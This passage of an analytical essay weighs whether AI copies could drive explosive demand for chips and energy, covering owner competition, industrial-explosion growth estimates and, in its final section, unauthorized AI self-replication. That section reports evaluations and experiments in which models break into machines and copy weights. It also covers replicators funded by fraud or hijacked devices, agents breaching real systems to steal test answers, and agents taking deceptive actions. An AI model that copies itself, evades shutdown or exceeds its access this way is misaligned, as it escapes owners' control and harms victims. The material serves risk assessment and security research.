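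Shulman and Bostrom make this argument in a discussion of well-being, and some philosophers would not count such odd preferences toward it. A designer could instead give digital minds preferences for friendship, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy those preferences in virtual reality. In their view, this would meet most of the philosophers' conditions and still cost little. A very large population of such minds might therefore want little beyond the hardware they ran on.

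An AI copy with modest preferences would not demand luxuries, but it would still need hardware and the other resources required to run it, which make up nearly all the demand from today's AI models. Owners also run copies for the work they do, and that work may use a lot of resources whatever the copies want for themselves. For example, a copy that designs steel mills adds to the demand for steel even if it is content with little.

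Minds that need little energy could even increase total demand, if people decided that creating them was good. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to support one human for a month might support ten digital minds for a year. They say this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. They are concerned with sharing resources fairly, but someone who accepted the argument might also want to use any spare energy to create more such minds, because each one needs so little.

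### Competing owners

So far, this view treats owners as free to choose how many copies to run. An owner with rivals has less freedom. Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year. If one doubles its hardware and the other doesn't, the first earns $13 billion and the second $5 billion. If both double, each earns $7 billion. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by expanding, so both expand and end up poorer, with twice as much hardware between them. (The figures are invented.)

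AI companies' spending on computing fits this pattern, though it would also fit a rush to serve new customers. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Theo Browne, who runs a service offering access to many AI models, told Mint that the contest to build the smartest model had become "a race for who can make the most expensive thing".

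The same pressure affects training. Separate research by Epoch AI, cited by Hindustan Times, found that the cost of training the leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, even as matching an older model has become much cheaper. AI companies have been using at least some of their efficiency gains to build better models than their rivals'.

Rivalry is still a fact about owners, so it doesn't refute the third view, but it means demand can grow explosively even if every owner would prefer slower growth. The two companies in the example would both be better off under an enforceable agreement, but either one would lose half its income if it made the promise alone.

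Restraint by most owners wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a hundred owners run 10,000 copies each, and 99 of them agree never to run more. If the last one doubles its copies every year, it will have 1.28 million after seven years, more than the other 99 combined. Within a single population, the copies that replicate most could outnumber the rest in the same way. A system that could copy itself without permission could multiply even if no owner wanted it to.

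If the other 99 owners keep their chips running, the hundredth has to buy new ones, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. If those companies limited supply, or governments limited exports, they could hold back an owner who ignored everyone else's agreement. Thousands of settlers, by contrast, could ignore the Royal Proclamation of 1763 because they could reach the land on foot.

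### How to tell this view from the first

If copies increasingly found their own work and paid for more copies, AI use would depend less on people's working hours. The economists Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens looked for this change in the token use of Ramp's business customers. If use were even through the week, Sunday's share would be 14.3%. It was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and had dropped to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. They concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

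This supports the third view, since the number of copies working for these businesses appears to fall every weekend for lack of orders rather than chips. However, Ramp's data cover only what its customers buy. They exclude AI companies' use of their own models for research, where copies may be most likely to help make more copies.

The two views would be easiest to tell apart if each task came to need much less computing while customers ordered no more work than before. If orders decide how many copies run, some machines would sit idle and owners would buy fewer new ones. If copying itself drives demand, new copies would fill the idle machines and find other work that paid for their hardware, and purchases of new machines would continue.

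Who pays for new hardware also matters. In its latest quarter OpenAI made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay for staff, while Anthropic lost $567 million, according to Financial Times figures quoted in Freedom Bunker. OpenAI's copies were therefore not yet earning enough to pay for the company's expansion, which depended on investors who expected them to earn more later. The case for explosive copying would be much stronger if the copies' own earnings paid for continued growth in hardware purchases after investors had stopped contributing.

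## How fast machines could build more chips, power plants and factories

Even if AI copies earn enough to buy more hardware, the hardware still has to be manufactured. Some people think growth will be limited by how many chips and how much electricity existing factories and power plants can produce. Those who expect explosive growth answer that machines could build more factories and power plants, which would raise the limit. Much of their disagreement is about how long a set of machines would take to produce another set like itself, which we can estimate roughly from ordinary industrial statistics.

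### Why a second factory doesn't help much today

New factories are of little use today without new workers to run them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts from this point in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He writes that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

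Robots that could do any manual job would remove the reason for investing so little. If a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour, it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of round-the-clock work. Automated factories could then build more automated factories and the robots to staff them. This feedback loop is called an industrial explosion.

Growth theory supports the same conclusion, but Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* cautions that factors other than the labour shortage may also be holding growth at its present rate.

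### Robots building robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and follow its advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double each worker's output, that better management could triple a firm's output, and that people leaving desk jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these would produce a one-time twelvefold gain, which they round down to tenfold.

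Robots then replace the manual workers. One plant can make motors while another makes the machine tools for the motor plant, so no single robot has to copy itself. In the last stage, nanotechnology, tiny machines build things almost atom by atom, and their numbers might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this estimate on fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and rats, which need about six weeks. Rats show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but nobody knows how to design a rat-like machine that could build a chip plant.

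The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar think it might double in about a year if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies. They reach this figure in two ways.

One is to divide the value of America's manufacturing equipment and buildings by what manufacturers produce with them each year:

$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion a year = 2.1 years

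(Forethought prints both amounts in billions, but they must be trillions, because the whole American economy produced about $26 trillion in 2022. The ratio is the same either way.) If manufacturers reinvested everything continuously, compounding would shorten the doubling time to 0.69 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. Labour accounts for roughly half of the cost, but Davidson and Hadshar expect factories that run day and night to make up for that. They then guess that better management by AI would cut the time by a factor of two to four, from 2.1 years to between six months and a year. The calculation leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that supply the factories.

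The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over about ten years of production. If the number of robots is to double in a year, the number of factories has to double too, and the robots' work has to cover the cost of those factories much sooner.

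Suppose 30% of the robot's price now goes towards the factory. With a doubling time of T years,

cost per robot = $100,000 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 10 / T)

earnings per robot = $240,000 × T

The two are equal when T is about 1.3 years. If the factory accounted for the whole price, T would be two years. Davidson and Hadshar make the same correction less formally and get one to two years, then halve that, assuming AI replaces expensive designers and managers. Their appendix ends with a less precise doubling time of "a few years, rather than months or decades", which fits the evidence better than the one-year headline.

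### An economy with two industries

An estimate based on one factory or one robot misses most of the supply chain, but input-output tables cover all of it. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output, such as the ore and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. In 1945, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

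The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. In a hypothetical economy with only machine factories and power stations, making $100 of machinery a year takes $100 of equipment and $20 of electricity, and generating that electricity takes another $100 of equipment. So $200 of equipment produces $100 of new equipment a year. If a tenth of the equipment wears out annually, $20 of the new equipment replaces it, and the other $80 adds 40% to the stock. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore 0.4 a year, and the economy doubles every 1.7 years.

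With hundreds of industries, the same sum becomes

x = A × x + D × x + g × B × x

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A is the materials and services it uses up, D is the equipment it has to replace, and B is all the equipment and buildings it needs. A computer searches for the mix of industries that allows the highest growth rate, g.

A real economy starts with the wrong mix of industries. Suppose the invented economy begins with $160 of power stations and only $40 of machine factories, so it has more electricity than it can use. At first, all the new machinery should go into machine factories. After 1.4 years the two industries are in balance. If they then grow together, electricity capacity takes 3.5 years from the start to double, then only 1.7 years to double again. The shortage of machine factories slows growth only temporarily, because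 machine factories can produce the machinery for more machine factories.

### What the American tables give

Binder applied this method to the United States in a series of articles called *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used the detailed tables for 2017, the latest available, which cover about 400 industries. He added government figures on how much equipment each industry owns, how fast that equipment wears out and how many hours plants run. He assumed that AI and robots could do all the work but that production methods stayed as they were in 2017.

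The table gives the growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, as in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Mining needs twice the equipment | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
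| Equipment and buildings take time to come into use | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The doubling times in the first four rows are all under two years. Tables for other industrial countries give similar rates, so the result isn't specific to America.

Robots and data centres make up only 1.4% and 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Far more goes into buildings and machines that make other machines, with construction rising from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. According to Binder's essay, robots and chips costing ten times as much would make no significant difference, but in the series itself that change cuts growth from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

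His essay also estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to come from halving the growth rate before building delays. The last row of the table includes the delays, which lengthen the doubling time to between two and three years. That is still much faster than today, when physical output takes decades to double.

Vasco Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables describe how quickly machines could reproduce if AI did all the work, but provide no evidence about whether it will.

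### Why electricity comes last

The rates in the table apply to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery and construction. Binder also modelled the shift itself, keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production could double within months, because America makes so little of either compared with what fast growth would require. Electricity production would grow more slowly, because the industry is already large, so redirecting output towards it gains less, and because power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar they earn.

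In the model, electricity output doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. The first doubling would take 2.4 years if plants ran day and night and every new power station worked as soon as it was paid for, but realistic building times lengthen it to about four.

Doubling electricity generation in four years would require it to grow about 19% a year, more than six times as fast as world generation has grown recently. It would also require building transmission lines much faster than advanced economies do now. Much of the delay in building these lines comes from permits, which robots wouldn't speed up.

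The money available at the start matters less than one might expect. Suppose investors divert a share s of today's output each year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything. If that sector grows at rate g and needs k dollars of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, it matches the whole existing economy after

t = ln(1 + g × k / s) / g

years. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, putting in 13% of output, about what America now spends on buildings and equipment, gives 4.5 years. Putting in 0.1% gives 12.5 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 causes a delay of only eight years, because the automated sector does most of its own growing. However, this assumes that investors can buy whatever the new sector lacks at ordinary prices. Binder expects them to bid against everyone else for machine tools and construction crews, so that physical goods at first become more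 expensive and factories may even hire more people.

### Cheaper machines and older methods

Industry chose its 2017 methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. If labour became cheap and machines could double in a year, other methods would make more sense. Binder estimates that switching to them would raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

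Some of the gain comes from leaving out everything that exists only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. He is most confident of this part, which takes growth to 0.88 a year by itself. Another part comes from running average factories more like the best ones. A third comes from building lighter machines that wear out quickly, which would be a better investment than durable ones. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so the machine would matter for only a small part of its life. The figures for how much lighter machines could be came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

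Older production methods also allow faster growth. If labour had been free, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017, because its factories used more workers and less machinery. For 97 industries whose products were similar enough to compare, Binder let a computer pick the cheapest method from five years. Combined with most of the other changes, this gave growth rates of 1.7 to 1.8 a year. Nobody has tried running a 1947 steel mill with robots, so this range is less reliable than the 0.6 a year from current methods.

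Better energy technology could speed up growth further. The time a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it limits how fast it can multiply. Binder calculates that this time is about 1.6 years in an economy running on present-day solar panels, counting the whole supply chain, which limits growth to about 0.64 a year. He then designed a system that combines a thin plastic solar film, meant to last a single year, with batteries made from iron ore. Even with power lines 1,000 kilometres long, and after allowing for the factories and for building delays, the system could double in 16 days. That is an upper limit on growth for one industry, and it relies on solar cells that nobody makes on a large scale and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours.

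### Robots in late 2026

The Japanese company FANUC has run a plant near Mount Fuji since 2001 where robots assemble more robots day and night, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). This hasn't started an industrial explosion in the quarter of a century since. Assembly is only one step in making a robot, and other factories still have to supply the steel, bearings and chips.

Industrial robot arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms, but until recently engineers had to program every movement in advance. According to Binder, writing in August 2026, robots trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sold a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder didn't think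 existing AI was close to doing all the cognitive work that people do, and said his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

Humanoid robots also start from very low numbers. When Forethought's note appeared in May 2025, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000. One version of Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year after full automation. Starting from 100,000, that would take between seven and eight doublings, or about one every six months. Car makers could help at the beginning by converting existing plants. Still, the high-demand goods that Davidson and Hadshar cite, such as smartphones and solar panels, doubled only about every two years.

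### Could chip plants keep up?

Robots and AI workers need chips, and the most advanced ones come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says chip production is probably the slowest of the feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. Readers of Binder's series raised the same worry, asking whether any amount of money could double leading-edge chip production every year, given how long the specialised equipment takes to make.

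Binder replied that chip-making is a small part of a fast-growing economy, so investors could make up for long delays by starting more plants earlier. A simple formula shows how far this works. If an industry could grow at 0.8 a year with no delays, and new plants start producing L years after somebody pays for them, its growth rate g satisfies

g = 0.8 × e^(−g × L)

| Delay before a new plant produces | Growth rate | Doubling time |
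|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 31 months |

Long delays greatly slow the growth of chip plants but do not stop it. Chip-making could therefore lag well behind machinery and steel, and work that needed the newest chips would grow no faster than the supply of those chips.

The formula assumes that a builder can duplicate a chip plant by spending enough. This is less plausible for the machines that print advanced chips, because only ASML makes them and they depend on specialised parts from many suppliers. Binder's tables group all semiconductors into one industry, and he accepts that this could obscure such a bottleneck. Builders could more easily expand production of older, less efficient chips, but running AI on them would take more electricity.

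Only about 12% of advanced processor production goes to AI, so the number of AI processors could double three times without new plants if other buyers gave up theirs. There is no similar supply of high-bandwidth memory to redirect, so manufacturers would have to convert or build memory plants. One of Binder's readers suggested that chip production might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling rather than at the first.

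### Tasks, rules and buyers

Most economists expect much less from AI than this. In the best-known low estimate, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years. He estimated that AI could affect roughly a fifth of work tasks, that companies would find it worthwhile to automate about a quarter of those within the decade, and that the average cost saving would be around 15%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%, and extra investment brings the effect on output to about 1%.

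Acemoglu rejects the premise that AI will take over nearly all work, though he doesn't dispute how fast machines could reproduce. If AI automates only 5% of tasks, as he estimates, factories will still run short of people. Binder objects that Acemoglu more or less assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities. AI has improved a great deal since then, so Acemoglu's list of tasks is out of date. But Binder's calculation requires machines to do the work of construction crews, miners and machinists, and people still do most of that work.

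In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. The reply is that electricity and computers made workers more productive but could not produce more workers. Clancy's argument still applies if AI falls short of full automation, because AI would then resemble those earlier technologies.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in every 20, production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This works if many people could learn the remaining task, such as inspecting welds, but much less well if the task takes ten years of training, since few of the displaced workers could help in time.

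Regulation could slow growth more. Binder thinks a ban would fail because any country that allowed automated factories would soon be far richer and better armed than those that didn't. The formula for a small automated sector supports his view, since a late or modest start delays growth by only a few years. But a large factory is easy to see and needs power lines, ore and chips from other places. An agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips would be hard to reach but easier to enforce than a ban on every workshop.

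Growth could stay fast under rules that only slow construction. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, a podcast with Binder, describes roughly yearly doubling as continuing even under heavy regulation. Binder's own figures show somewhat slower growth. If construction took four years, money would sit in unfinished buildings for an average of two years, and growth would fall to about 0.48 a year, with a doubling time of 17 months. Companies might also take years to adopt AI, which would delay the growth without changing its eventual rate. Binder considers this delay minor compared with the uncertainty over when such AI will arrive.

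Raw materials would slow growth less than energy would. Mining is about 1% of output, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer copper, nickel and iron ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed ten times as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.32 a year, and nearly all of the drop would come from oil and gas. An economy running on solar power and batteries instead would grow at 0.45 a year, before accounting for building delays. This estimate is somewhat too high because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which isn't enough to last the night.

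Finally, somebody has to want all these goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary consumers could absorb three or four doublings. After that, growth would depend on the machines' owners and their goals. The machines could keep multiplying long after most people had enough if their owners wanted something without an obvious limit, such as a larger army than their neighbour's.

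### Where the frontier ends

Growth at these rates would soon reach physical limits. The table starts from today's economy and assumes that fuel, metal and energy use grow at the same rate as output. World energy use is now about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts.

| Limit | Growth from today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable oil mostly used up | 4-fold | 2 |
| Natural gas runs short | 8- to 10-fold | about 3 |
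| Copper ore nears the poorest grade that miners can process | 10-fold | 3 to 4 |
| Waste heat warms the planet about as much as today's greenhouse gases | 75-fold | 6 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 300-fold | 8 |

Several of these limits can be avoided. Solar or nuclear power can replace oil and gas, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Coal would last much longer than oil or gas, but burning it on this scale would be disastrous for the climate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues more generally that the resources now in use could not support 30 times today's output. Thirtyfold growth is about five doublings, so economies would have to switch materials and fuels within about a decade.

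Waste heat is harder to avoid, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, today's use is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Six doublings would raise that to 2.5 watts, not far below the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Ten doublings would raise it to 40 watts, a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Solar panels add less heat than reactors, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land.

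The number of doublings left depends on whether one counts robots or energy use. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 100 trillion humanoid robots, each using as much power as a human body. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings from the 100,000 humanoids of 2025, but using that much sunlight would take only about nine doublings of today's energy use. Robots seem to have far more room to grow because there are so few of them now.

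If energy use took four years to double, then two, then a year and a half each time, eight doublings, or roughly a 250-fold increase, would take about 15 years. The colonial and later United States population took two centuries, from 1690 to 1890, to grow about 300-fold. Its growth slowed well before settlers had filled the continent. American families had been getting smaller for most of a century by 1890, when the census could no longer trace a continuous frontier line. Machine growth could slow early too, as good sites run out and owners find better uses for their money than another factory.

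The conflict over land would also start long before panels covered all of it. After four doublings, or about nine years on the same schedule, a solar-powered economy would need panels over roughly 5% of the world's land, an area about the size of Australia.

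## Whether AI systems could multiply without permission

The robots and factories in these calculations all have owners, who can stop building more or switch them off. The view that owners and goals decide demand depends on owners having that control. It would not hold for an AI system that could spread by itself, because nobody would be choosing how many copies to run.

Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to new hardware and keeps the copies running without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica only if it works on another machine and includes the weights and all the software the model needs to run. So the system first needs access to the weights. Companies keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers, and a running copy normally can't read the file it came from, but anyone can download an open-weight model.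 The system also needs hardware, which it must pay to rent unless it takes over somebody else's machines. The copies then have to survive attempts to shut them down. For their numbers to compound, each copy must be able to do all of this again.

### Testing the steps one at a time

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, tracks these abilities with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations the institute had released earlier that year. The evaluations cover obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy on it and keeping the copy there. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy computing from a cloud provider. The models work on simplified versions in a controlled setting and normally get ten attempts at each.

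On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and compute, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running. A real replicator would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, its chance of completing all four in one attempt would be 13%.

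The UK AI Security Institute considered the models unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously.

### From Fudan to Palisade

A year before that report, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had claimed that AI had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they ran ten trials with each of two models. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them software tools for doing it, and the models already had access to the machine they were copying to. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the work. The headlines overstated the result, which showed that fairly ordinary models could carry out a long technical instruction.

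*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, removed part of that help by requiring its models to break into the target machine before installing anything on it.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open weights) | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (earlier generation) | 6% |
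| GPT-5 (earlier generation) | 0% |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed a Qwen model's weights rather than their own, while the Qwen models copied themselves. In one demonstration, a copy that an agent had set up broke into another machine and produced another working copy, and the chain continued for three steps.

In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test machines to "soft jelly" because the researchers had given them weaknesses to find. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes of weights through a company's network at every step would attract attention, although the transfer takes only 80 seconds on a ten-gigabit link.

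Even so, a success rate of 33% may be enough for the population of copies to grow. It grows if each copy sets up more than one lasting successor before somebody removes it. A copy that could try ten similar machines would succeed on about three of them, if nobody noticed its failures.

Two incidents in 2026 took place outside the laboratory. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. thezvi's *AI #178* describes this as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models attacked real systems because a misconfigured exercise had left them connected to the internet. These incidents show that agents can get into outside machines without their developers intending it. The incidents are not evidence that an AI has tried to establish a lasting population of copies,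 because the agents were pursuing test tasks.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Even without seeking power, a model might copy itself if copying helped with the task or a person told it to.

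### Forty chips' worth of television boxes

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether AI models could spread without data centres by running on poorly secured home devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, which is a seventh of Epoch AI's figure for a person's eight-hour day.

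The second set tested whether models could spread across eight simulated devices whose security the researchers had made trivially easy to get past. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was far too big to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on them. No other open model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, and none of the models small enough to run on the devices could yet manage replication.

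Anthropic projects that small models will be able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The projection is based on a general index of AI ability, which may not track this skill well.

If small models become able to replicate without permission, they could run on networks of hijacked devices. Kimwolf, a network of this kind controlled by criminals, infected more than two million devices at its peak. Anthropic calculated that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, one for every 15 devices. Their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 H100 chips. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, the same capacity would cost about $1 million a year.

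### What fraud could pay for

Rented chips would support many more copies. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examined whether AI agents outside anyone's control could build up a large population. In its scenario, a model's weights get out through an open release, a theft or the model's own actions. The agents then earn money, use it to rent or buy hardware, and run more copies. The report found no decisive barrier to their reaching thousands or even millions of "human-equivalents", each able to do about as much work as a person.

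METR's example of how AI agents could earn money was business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a company to send them money. If AI agents took 5% of that market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If they earned $300 million and paid the same rent of $3 an hour per chip, they could rent about 11,400 H100s. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's chips, these could do the work of about 170,000 people. The range around that figure is 10,000 to 7 million, which roughly matches METR's range.

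| Who runs the copies | H100 equivalents | Share of world stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator on two million television boxes | 40 | 0.0003% |
| Agents with 5% of the fraud market | 11,400 | under 0.1% |
| Agents with the whole fraud market | 230,000 | 1.4–1.9% |
| OpenAI, for running its models in October 2025 | 480,000 | 3–4% |

All the revenue from this criminal market would pay for less than half the hardware one company was already using to serve its customers. To match the number of copies that owners run willingly, unauthorized copies would also need to earn money from ordinary work.

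Renting chips wouldn't by itself add to the world's stock of chips either, but hijacked devices do use additional electricity. If each television box drew five watts, two million of them would use ten megawatts, almost 200 times what 40 H100s need with their cooling. Unauthorized copies could therefore waste electricity per copy and still have almost no effect on total electricity demand.

### Why such populations might stay small

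Good models need a lot of hardware in one place. A security director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said a frontier-level system needs at least 8 to 16 graphics processors (GPUs, such as the H100), and some designs need 72 or more. At $3 an hour each, eight GPUs would cost about $210,000 a year, and the first copy would have to raise that money by itself. Another interviewee, a software engineer, described models that run on computers costing less than $5,000 as "really not that smart". That may soon be out of date, because small models have been improving quickly.

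The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that smarter AI will also push up the price of renting compute (relayed in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 467*). If one H100 could do the job of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year. At that price, $300 million would rent only 1,200 chips for a year. To pay such rents, unauthorized agents would have to earn about as much per chip as legitimate companies, which would probably have better models and wouldn't have to hide from their customers.

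Defenders would be removing copies while the AI made new ones. Mirai, an earlier program that spread through home devices, gives some idea of how fast removal can be. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that 92% of Mirai infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If the same share of remaining infections disappeared each day, the number halved every 3.8 days with quarantine and every 7.2 days without notification.

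A replicator has to double faster than that. Anthropic estimated that Gemma, running at the speed of the television boxes, would need 71 to 150 hours, or about three to six days, to set up one new installation. It could grow just fast enough to outpace quarantine if each installation took three days, but not if each took six. Even at six days, it could still grow slowly where nobody told the customers.

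In practice, Gemma would have a harder time than this suggests. A copy needs 15 boxes, each holding two of the model's layers, so losing any one stops the copy until a spare takes over. At the quarantine rate, a copy would lose its first box after about nine hours on average.

### Why they might grow

An AI system that runs on stolen hardware doesn't need an income. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. The worm runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over, so the victims pay for the chips and power, and each new infection costs the attacker nothing. No AI company can cut the worm off, because it doesn't use any company's service. Earlier worms could be stopped by patching one weakness, but that wouldn't stop this one, because it works out a different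 attack for each target.

Some agents could replicate by copying very little data. *Personality self replicators*, a 2026 essay, points out that agents such as OpenClaw run on a company's model and are defined by text files totaling around 50 kilobytes. Those files are ten million times smaller than Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights, so moving them would attract no notice. But each copy would need an account with a model provider, and the provider could close it. The security director in *Signals in the Noise* considered traffic to such providers the most reliable sign of an unauthorized agent.

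Replicators might also adapt. Hintze (2026) found in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that small models can copy themselves with changes and evolve, and that selection improves them. But selection also favours fewer copying errors, and a language model can reduce its errors to zero. Unlike any organism, it would then stop evolving.

A small start would give little protection if growth were fast. Going from 40 H100 equivalents to 1% of the world's stock takes about 12 doublings, or three months at one doubling a week. But television boxes could never supply that much computing, since it would take six to eight billion of them, nearly one for every person alive. A large unauthorized population would have to get into data centres, and Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes researchers who mention models that breach data centres rapidly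 or trick people out of computing credits. But data centre owners have security staff and electricity bills, so they are much more likely than television viewers to notice somebody else using their machines.

Unauthorized copying seems likely to be a security problem well before it much affects demand for chips or electricity. Settler squatters gained lasting control of large areas where governments eventually recognised and defended their claims. A government or company that sheltered unauthorized copies could likewise give them far more hardware than they could steal, but their numbers would then again depend on an owner's decision.
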